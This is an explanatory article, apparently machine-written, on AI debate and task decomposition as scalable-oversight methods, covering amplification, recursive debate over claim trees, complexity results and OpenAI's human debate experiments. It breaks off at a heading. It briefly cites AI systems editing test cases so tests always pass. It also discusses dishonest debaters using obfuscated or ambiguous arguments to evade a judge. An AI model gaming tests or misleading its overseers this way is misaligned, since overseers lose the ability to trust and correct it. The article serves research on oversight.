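# Debate protocols that break claims into subclaims

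## What are debate and task decomposition, and why combine them?

Debate and task decomposition are ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check themselves. Task decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones and combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge, whose decision sets their rewards. Researchers at OpenAI published influential versions of both in 2018, and much of the theory since then combines the two by having the debaters split a claim into subclaims and argue about one of them.

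### Scalable oversight

Training an AI system requires a signal of how well it is doing. In Go, the rules supply that signal. For many other tasks, a person supplies it by demonstrating the work or rating it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the material to judge the result. The usual fallback is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, but optimising hard for it can go badly wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software engineering, where AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that the tests always pass.

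Scalable oversight refers to methods for giving an AI correct feedback on tasks its human supervisors cannot check directly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example used from here on. A company trains an AI system to write large, complex changes to an existing program. Each change touches many functions, and each function may call libraries that other people wrote. A human expert could review a change line by line, but reviewing every change the system produces during training would be very expensive, and even careful reviewers miss bugs. The supervisor needs a way to reward good changes and penalise bad ones without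 understanding each change in full.

### Factored cognition and amplification

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can answer hard questions by splitting them into small ones, each answerable with little context. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, explains it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. The copies can do about 25 hours of work in total. If each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time labour. What such an arrangement could and couldn't do is an open question.

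Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called amplification, which trains an AI to imitate a human who splits a question and hands the parts to copies of the AI. Given a question, the human picks a subquestion and the model answers it. After several rounds, the human answers the original question, and the model learns to predict that answer from the question alone. At first the model responds at random, so the human can answer only what they could have answered unaided. Once the model has learned those answers, the human can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easier ones. The model then learns the new answers too, and the range of questions grows. Each pass performs one level of splitting and trains the model on the result, so nobody has to run the full hierarchy of assistants. A second model learns to imitate the human's choices, which reduces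 the human time needed.

To check the code change using amplification, the human would ask which functions the change affects and whether each one behaves correctly. To answer for one function, a copy of the model would ask about the steps inside it, and another copy would ask about the libraries those steps call. Each copy would return its answer to whoever asked, until the human could say whether the whole change is sound. This process examines every part, including the many that have no faults.

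The supervisor has to trust the split. A function-by-function review can miss a bug in how two functions interact, for instance when each works alone but both write to the same file. The supervisor also has to trust the answers to the parts. If a verdict depends on 100 subquestions and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 answers are right only about 37% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting because one correct answer required several correct answers below it.

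Those experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding where an element ends up after many applications of the same reshuffling. Amplification solved all five with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the tasks, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But that procedure was a hand-written algorithm standing in for a human. The results show that the training process can be stable without an outside source of correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. They think people can, because the bar is low. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. This is a reasonable argument that each round can improve on the last, but a weaker argument that the final answers will be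 correct, since small errors at the lower levels carry into everything above them.

### The basic debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who described debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), came to the idea while trying to understand amplification better. In their basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the first answer and skip the debate.

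Here is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate over the code change:

1. One AI, the coder, submits the change and defends it. The other, the reviewer, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
2. The coder traces through the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks a single step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as the coder says.
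4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production environment runs a version of the library that differs from the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up which version is in production, which takes a minute and doesn't require understanding the whole change. Irving and colleagues compare this to a novice watching two professionals play Go. The novice can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about all the games they might have played.

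Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their one experiment, a toy experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, and on 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. However, neither program could misreport a pixel, which removes most of the ways a debater might mislead a person.

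In debate, the supervisor doesn't have to check every part, but has to trust the opponent to point out the flaws. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. If the reviewer never notices the library version, the coder wins and the judge sees much the same debate as if the code had no bug, so a single transcript proves little. The hope is that long training against a capable opponent will make false answers a losing strategy.

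### Claim trees and what counts as success

Both methods work on a claim tree. The top claim, such as "this change is correct", rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, and so on down to claims a human can judge. The tree's width, q, is the number of subclaims under each claim, and its depth, d, is the number of levels of splitting, so the bottom level has q<sup>d</sup> claims. If the claim about the code change splits into 20 claims about functions, each of those into 20 claims about steps, and each of those into 20 claims about libraries, then q is 20, d is 3, and the bottom level has 8,000 claims. Amplification depends, directly or through training, on answers to all 8,000, while a debate reaches only one of them.

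The judge decides the debate, and in practice may be a model trained to predict human verdicts, since human time is scarce. Mathematical work replaces the judge's opinions with a human-judgement oracle, which answers one small yes-or-no question per query. Proofs count how many times a protocol queries the oracle and assume nothing about how it reaches its answers. They also treat those answers as the truth about the bottom claims, which amounts to assuming an infallible human. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that critics often object to this assumption.

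A protocol, meaning a set of rules for the debate and its rewards, should have two properties. Completeness means that a debater who defends a true answer can win. In the code change example, a coder who submitted good code can defend it against any reviewer. Soundness means that a debater who defends a false answer can be beaten, so whatever the coder argues for faulty code, some reviewer has a winning reply. Either property is easy to get alone, since a judge can guarantee soundness by rejecting every change or completeness by accepting every change. The definitions also don't limit how much computation the honest side needs to win, so a protocol could have both properties and still be useless for training because a winning reply would take a thousand years to find.

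### Complexity classes

Theorists measure a protocol by how hard a question it can settle, using classes from computational complexity theory. In the definitions below, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and "exponential" means growing far faster, for example doubling with each added symbol.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
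- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard.
- **MA** is NP with a checker that may toss coins and may, with small probability, make a mistake.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof itself can be exponentially long.

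Each class contains the ones listed before it. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy in which P corresponds to a human who answers unaided and NP to a human who checks an answer with its supporting evidence, while debate between ideal players reaches PSPACE. They stress that this is an analogy and that they do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues doubt that an AI's advantage should be understood as superior computation. They think an AI that outperforms people will more likely have learned facts about the world that people have not. The classes are still useful for comparing protocols, because they show which problems a limited judge could decide with each one under ideal conditions.

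### What a combination might gain

Amplification and debate rest on similar assumptions about people. According to Irving and colleagues, debate requires that lying be harder than arguing against a lie in front of a human judge, while standard amplification requires that lying be harder than *questioning* a lie when a human chooses the questions. A human questioner might never think to ask which library version is in production. A reviewer as capable as the coder and rewarded for finding bugs is more likely to ask. For this reason, Irving and colleagues suggest training amplification's questioner as an adversary, which brings the two methods close together.

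Combining the two makes sense because splitting a claim lets a debate end at a question small enough for a person to settle. Adding an opponent also removes the need to answer all 8,000 bottom claims correctly, and the opponent can object when a split leaves something out.

The combination also changes who does the splitting. In amplification, the question is split by a human, or a model of one, who wants the right answer. In a debate, it is usually split by the debater with a claim to defend, who may benefit from breaking an easy question into parts that are harder to judge than the whole. The opponent must then choose the right branch at every level. If the code change has one faulty claim at the bottom of its tree, a reviewer who guesses at random finds it once in 8,000 debates. A better reviewer might find it much more often, unless the coder has produced an obfuscated argument, which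 both debaters know contains an error that neither can locate. Does a design that uses both ideas avoid the weakness of each, or does the search for the flaw bring back the same difficulty?

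## How does recursive debate check a large tree of claims by following one path?

Recursive debate is the most direct way to add an opponent to task decomposition. One debater splits a claim into parts and answers each one, and the other picks a part to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed part until it is small enough for the judge to evaluate. The judge rules only on this claim at the bottom of the tree, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

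### The protocol

Papers on debate usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. In the code review, Alice would be the coder and Bob the reviewer. The version below follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues, with a consistency check (step 3) that Li and colleagues spell out:

1. Alice answers the top question, for example by claiming that the code change is correct.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true.
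3. The judge, or a simple program, checks that these answers would add up to her claim if they were all right. If they wouldn't, she loses.
4. Bob picks a subclaim that he thinks Alice has answered wrongly.
5. Alice now has to defend that answer, so the debate returns to step 2 with a smaller claim.
6. After d rounds, the judge settles the claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

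One path can be enough because the consistency check requires Alice's answers to the parts to add up to her answer for the whole. If her top claim is false, at least one of those answers must be wrong, since correct answers would add up to the correct answer for the whole. Bob picks a wrong one, and the same reasoning applies at each level down until Alice is defending a false claim that the judge can check. If her top claim is true, she can answer every part truthfully, and Bob has nothing false to pick. The protocol therefore has both completeness and soundness, as long as each player always knows which answers are right.

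The argument also needs a sound split, one that doesn't leave out, for example, how the functions in the code change interact. Li and colleagues let the check reject a split that is hard to verify, even a correct one, and whoever proposed it then loses. Another option is to add "these parts are enough to establish the claim" as another subclaim, so Bob can dispute it like any other.

Finally, the judge must hold Alice to her earlier claims. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice instead dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. If debaters could keep switching proposals, the debate would have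 to cover many branches.

For the same reason, a debater needs to find only one flaw, however many good points the opponent has made. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unnatural. A judge who has heard one convincing point and one misleading one may still believe the convincing point. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are even harder to judge this way, since no single piece has to be true for the conclusion to hold. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters making such arguments state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

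### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the prime numbers below some limit. If the limit is 16, the true count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. In each round she gives a count for each half of the disputed range, and the two counts must add up to her previous answer.

| Round | Alice's disputed claim | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
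|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 14–15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She had to put the extra prime somewhere, though she could have chosen a different place.

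Each doubling of the limit adds one round. A debate over all of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> numbers with up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds. The judge still only adds, subtracts and tests one number at the end.

The same halving works on a long chain of steps, such as a simulation. Alice gives the state at the midpoint and at the end, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. Checking a simulation of a million steps takes 20 rounds. This method requires each step to have exactly one correct result. Irving and colleagues point out that if the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no single step to object to. They leave open how to design a natural protocol for that case.

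Recursion also saves the debaters work. An AI may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in relatively few steps, but a person would need a much longer explanation to judge those steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the complexity theory of debate, describes a two-level case in which the AI's solution has 1,000 steps and each one expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out would take a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, for a total of 2,000.

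### A tree with 59,049 leaves

A tree of width 3 and depth 10 has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, leaves, which are the claims at the bottom. A debate on this tree lasts ten rounds, in which Alice states 30 subclaims and Bob makes ten choices. The judge then settles one leaf, and the other 59,048 go unchecked.

Suppose every subclaim must hold for the top claim to hold, and exactly one leaf is false, so only one path leads to the error. If Bob knows where the error is, he wins every debate. If he picks a branch at random at each step, he reaches the false leaf once in 59,049 debates on average, and he would need about 41,000 debates for a 50% chance of reaching it at least once.

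Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect, because Bob has to choose correctly ten times in a row:

| Chance that Bob picks the right branch in each round | Chance that he reaches the false leaf |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 33% (guessing) | 0.0017% |

In her interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described one debater as having a tree in mind while the other moves through it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, she said, you can be confident about the whole tree. The table shows that this confidence depends on the searcher. A sound leaf is good evidence for the other 59,048 leaves if a 99% Bob did the search, but hardly any evidence if the search was random.

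Li and colleagues proved that Bob can't make up for his ignorance by searching more cleverly if querying the judge is his only way to learn which leaves are true. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the full tree and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. Whatever method the checker uses on a tree like this one, it will accept some false version of the tree almost as often as the true version. The two acceptance rates differ by at most the number of queries divided by 59,049, which is 1.7 percentage points for 1,000 queries. Bob therefore needs to know about the flaw already when every part of a claim must be true. Random search works better when a claim can still hold with a few false parts, as in a majority vote, because a false claim at the top then requires several false claims below it.

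Training reduces this problem a little. An honest Alice never loses to a perfect judge, so over many debates even rare losses count against lying. But a penalty that occurs once in 59,049 debates would be too rare to distinguish from a real judge's mistakes.

### Why ideal debate reaches PSPACE

The main theoretical result about debate, from 2018, assumes that the opponent always knows which subclaims are false. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that returns yes or no, and ask what H can decide as the debate gets longer.

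With no debate, H answers the question alone, which covers the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, a, the answer is yes when *there exists* an a that makes H say yes. That is NP, with a as the proof. If Bob may reply with b, the answer is yes when there exists an a such that *for every* b, H still says yes. Each further statement adds another "there exists" for Alice or "for every" for Bob:

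∃a<sub>1</sub> ∀b<sub>1</sub> ∃a<sub>2</sub> ∀b<sub>2</sub> … H(question, a<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, …) = yes

The formula is true exactly when Alice has an opening statement that works against every reply, then a next statement that works against every further reply, and so on until she wins. Otherwise, Bob has a winning reply to whatever she says. So if both play perfectly, the winner shows whether the formula is true.

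According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. Irving and colleagues prove it in two lines by citing a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula.

The textbook result rests on the halving trick. A computer with m bits of memory can be in roughly 2<sup>m</sup> different states, so if it ever stops, it stops within about that many steps. Alice claims that it ends on "yes" and names its state at the midpoint, which is a "there exists" move. Bob picks the half to dispute, which is a "for every" move, since Alice's claim is true only if both halves are right. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after about m rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. The proof is a recursive debate on a tree of width 2 with about 2<sup>m</sup>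 leaves.

Such a debate also can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could play through every possible debate one after another, reusing the same memory, and work out who wins.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. For a computer with 100 bits of memory, Alice's first move may be to name the state it reaches after 2<sup>99</sup> steps, and Bob has to know whether she is right. No machine could run that many steps. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this and take the theorem to mean that, in principle, the judge need not be what limits the system. When the debaters are also limited, Alice can make an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither of them can find. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even the two-level protocol then fails.

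### How little the judge has to read

In the 2018 theorem, the judge can read the entire debate, which could be long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to look at. It models a problem as a circuit, a network of logic gates with two inputs each, and compares two ways of debating the circuit's output.

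In one protocol, the debaters walk from the output gate down to a single input. Alice chooses the next gate at some levels and Bob chooses it at others. The judge reads the route and then that input, which takes at most d + 1 bits for a circuit of depth d. In the other protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's values, one for the gate and one for each of its inputs. If the circuit has about a million gates, naming one takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

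This trick can also be applied to the judge's own algorithm in any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The debate gets longer, but the judge reads less, and the number of bits read grows with the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better for questions whose answer depends on every bit of the input, because the judge has to be able to look up any of those bits.

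This is encouraging about human time, but the number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure the effort of judging them. One bit might record which library version is in production, which is easy to look up, or whether a policy is fair, which could take much longer to decide. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 work did, so it reduces the judge's work without making the flaw any easier for a debater to find.

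### Debate and amplification on the same tree

Amplification can work on the same tree of 59,049 leaves, but it uses the tree differently.

| | Recursive debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the claim | Alice, who has an answer to defend | A human, or a model that imitates one |
| Who chooses the branch | Bob | Nobody, since every part gets an answer |
| Leaves that a correct result depends on | One, if Bob chooses well | All 59,049, directly or through training |
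| What the human sees | One line of argument and the leaf where it ends | One question and the answers to its parts |
| Feedback for training | One verdict on the whole debate | A target answer for each question |

Irving and colleagues call debate and amplification approximately equivalent. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined by either games of polynomial length or recursion to polynomial depth. Debate resembles the game and amplification resembles the recursion, so ideal versions of both should solve the same problems. Amplification uses a model to answer questions, a human or model to ask subquestions, and another to combine the answers. In debate, Alice, Bob and the judge fill these roles, respectively. Unlike amplification's questioner, which learns from the subquestions that people ask, Bob trains by trying to beat Alice.

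Bob's role can make debates much shallower. Suppose there are 1,024 possible holiday destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs about ten levels of splitting to find the best one, as in a knockout tournament. Debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists. In an online discussion of the debate paper, Irving made the same point about depth but thought it too early to tell the two methods apart in practice.

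Christiano argued in the same discussion that amplification becomes even more like debate if it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples. The model offers two answers, and a human decides which is better, asking the model subquestions to help. The main difference he saw was that in amplification the model answers each subquestion as if it were the top question, and the human judges that answer on its own merits, whereas in debate each answer is meant to help the side that gave it.

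Christiano saw debate's main advantage in letting these partisan debaters choose what to train on. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, whereas a debater who gains from exposing it can steer the debate there. In the tree above, an amplification process that followed one random path at a time would reach the bad leaf as rarely as Bob would by guessing. Debate has this advantage only to the extent that the debater can find the error.

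Debate also requires less of whoever splits the claim than amplification does. With perfect players, a true claim can win a debate whenever some tree supports it and the judge can verify every leaf. In amplification, somebody has to find such a tree without knowing the answer. For example, a debater who knows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can offer the subclaim that any finite list of primes leaves one out, and then show how to construct a missing one. A person who doesn't know the proof may never think to ask for that construction. Amplification could try a vast number of subquestions instead, but the model would then have to learn the result of a search too large for anyone to run.

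Debate is also easier to study in experiments with people. Barnes pointed out that acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, because no participant is allowed to know what the others have seen. A debate on the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

### Proposals to merge them

Irving and colleagues suggested adding an adversarial questioner to amplification and training debaters partly on statements that people wrote. Evan Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) went further and proposed training with amplification and debate at the same time.

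In Hubinger's procedure, the debaters are two copies of an amplified model, meaning a human who can consult the current model. After each argument, the amplified model checks whether the question has a sufficient answer. If it doesn't, the other side gives the next argument. The current model is then trained with a reward for producing the winning side's arguments, as in debate, and a penalty for differing from what the human would have said with its help, as in amplification. A further penalty discourages catastrophic behaviour, which the debaters can look for by inspecting each other's internal workings.

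Two settings determine how closely the procedure resembles amplification or debate. The first is the relative weight of the two training signals, which a developer can change until only one is left. The second is the length of the debate, since a debate that always stops after the first argument is just amplification. Hubinger liked that the procedure would behave like amplification on questions where amplification already gives good answers and become a debate where it doesn't.

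A commenter objected that the case for debate depends on both players playing a zero-sum game optimally, and that putting a human between the model and the game changes what optimal play is. For example, if you were advising a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, you would have to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time to balance their actual moves, whereas you would play each move equally often yourself. Similarly, a model whose arguments pass through a human might do best with arguments other than the ones that make debate favour honesty.

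Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification, so a shift in debate's optimal strategy did not worry him much. He also expected the model to become about as good as a human assisted by it, and the usual debate strategy should then return. This is a fair defence of debate as a training aid, but it removes much of the reason for having an opponent. If training ends in pure amplification, the final model again depends on all 59,049 answers, and debate has helped only if it directed training towards the answers that needed correcting.

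## What rules did experiments with human debaters add?

The theory of recursive debate assumes clear-cut claims, such as the number of primes in a range, and a judge who can't be distracted. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates about physics between people. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to avoid being caught, and the team changed the rules each time.

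### Debaters, judges and puzzles

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted people who know little about a subject to be able to get correct answers from experts. In *Writeup*, their account of the 2019 work, they argue that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers. Training an AI on the ratings of people who know less than it does would have the same problem.

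In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both understood the problem much better than the judge, who had to choose between the two answers. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles need little calculation but confuse most people. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. Good questions were hard to find. The team had trouble with one about slinkies because videos showed how they behave but nobody could convincingly explain why. Others turned out to be underspecified once somebody tried to build the dishonest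 case.

Finding judges was also difficult. Crowd workers rushed, and debates were unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that they eventually accepted only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected attentive people who would still find the puzzles hard. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. By then, judges had five minutes to judge the final round.

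The team gave up statistical comparisons early on because it wanted honesty's advantage to be obvious without them. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing, which was closer to fiddling around. The case for the rules therefore rests on the failures the team saw and on arguments about why each fix should work. The team did little to measure how much any rule helped.

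### Why free-form debate failed

At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. This made it hard for the honest debater to focus on the flaw in the other side's argument, which should have been possible in theory. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The opponent asked what that meant and then added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which points the debaters had answered.

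The dishonest debater could also set the terms of the discussion by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this breakdown tended to do worse than one who presented a positive case.

If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, Barnes told Filan, a layperson can't tell which accusation to look into. Reading more carefully would not solve this. The debaters do know which one to look into, so the rules need to use their knowledge.

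### Rounds of claims and objections

Barnes and colleagues divided the debate into rounds to stop the evasion. The debaters each write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, so neither gains by going first. An argument, including the claim it supports, can have at most 250 characters. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument and either concedes or challenges the objections to their own. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

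The judge assumes that one debater is completely honest, so one clear lie is enough to decide the debate. Looking for one clear lie is much easier than weighing two long arguments, and it is safe as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But it may be a poor training signal, because if both debaters are lying, the judge may not reliably reward the one who lies less, and a model would then have no gradual path towards honesty.

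The team also never settled what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. Debaters concede for tactical reasons. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better chance than that, even a weak one.

Using rounds didn't address arguments in which every claim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute the step from claims to conclusion by adding a question to every argument: "Given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better?" The judge still has to recognise that something is missing from the argument.

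The wording of that question reflects another change. The team at first asked whether claims were true, but found that this can be hard to decide. For example, "the king of France is bald" could be false, or it could have no truth value because France has no king. Under the new rule, both debaters answer a question and the judge picks the better answer. A debater who is unsure can say so and still beat an overconfident opponent.

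But "better" can mean many things. Barnes described a team in American policy debate, a competitive format for students, that argued judges should pick its answer because this would make policy debate more fun, which would benefit students. Filan asked why judges couldn't choose the answer closest to reality. Barnes replied that a true answer may be unhelpful, and that a rule against moral appeals would also exclude questions about what someone should do. She accepted that debates would sometimes depend on the consequences of choosing an answer.

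### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Short claims are often ambiguous. In the iceberg debates, one dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change. The debater claimed to mean the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and air together if the opponent disputed the spill. Explaining the switch used up the opponent's space and often failed to convince the judge. A rule against ambiguity wouldn't work, because honest debaters also say ambiguous things.

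Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. A better idea, which the team called cross-examination, came from a conversation between Christiano and Chelsea Voss. The system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that would help the debater most.

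Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it does, both counts are right, but they don't add up to the total because 5 is counted twice. If the copy's answer varies, the opponent can ask repeatedly and show the judge the contradiction.

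People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes for copying. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the original statement and replay it with that answer fixed. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question. One version let a debater challenge an answer and win outright if their own partner could tell it from the teammate's. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would succeed half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge.

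AI debaters would have other problems. A debater could refuse to be specific, for example by saying that a question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change). The debaters are copies of one model, and each may want to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must play the same move but cannot secretly agree on it.

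### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets debate solve harder problems in theory. Ordinary debate can only solve problems in PSPACE, and its halving method works only if Alice can write down the computer's state at the midpoint. Suppose the computer runs for 2<sup>100</sup> steps and has 2<sup>100</sup> bits of memory. Alice can only describe the midpoint loosely, and a vast number of exact states fit her description. If her final answer is wrong, no midpoint state can both follow from the start and lead to that answer. But she can mean one state when Bob disputes the first half and a different state when he disputes the second, like the debater with the iceberg.

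Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start, for any single bit of memory at any step of the computation. His question needs only 200 binary digits, 100 for the step and 100 for the position. If the copy answers consistently, Alice has in effect committed to a complete history of the computation, though nobody could write it down. Bob finds a step in that history that doesn't follow from the one before and uses halving to steer the debate there. The judge reads only the few bits involved. If Alice changes one of them, Bob asks the saved copy for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

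The same method works for problems in NEXP. Alice commits herself to the exponentially long proof and to the computation that checks it, and Bob only needs to expose one bad step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used "cross-examination" for a different protocol, in which Bob names one wrong gate. That protocol has no saved copies and can't settle more than ordinary debate can.

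In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) says a training method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human has a strategy that makes any optimal model answer correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to verify the answer. One commenter objected that physical machines can't solve problems this hard, so no trained model would be optimal and the safety argument wouldn't apply. Another thought it was still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as a proof that a learning algorithm works with unlimited data is some reason to trust the algorithm.

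The objection is serious for cross-examination, because Bob would have to know how the copy would answer a question about any of 2<sup>200</sup> bits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the NEXP result, like the PSPACE one, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This leaves open whether real models could follow the protocols and whether limited computation would favour the dishonest side. The team had hoped that models would have clever shortcuts for such problems, but by December 2020 Barnes and Christiano thought this was too optimistic.

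### Paying to choose the branch

If a randomly selected debater chooses which part of an argument to debate next, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they are selected, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. Barnes worried about such draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

To fix this, debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are willing, a random one of them chooses, and if neither is, the debate ends.

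For example, suppose a debater loses 1 point for each choice and gains 20 for a win. An honest debater who needs ten choices to reach a flaw finishes 10 points ahead, while a dishonest debater who makes ten choices attacking a sound argument finds no flaw and loses 10 points. But an honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is would also expect to lose points by searching. On the tree of 59,049 leaves, ten random choices would lose 10 points for almost no chance of winning 20.

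### Probabilities and dependent answers

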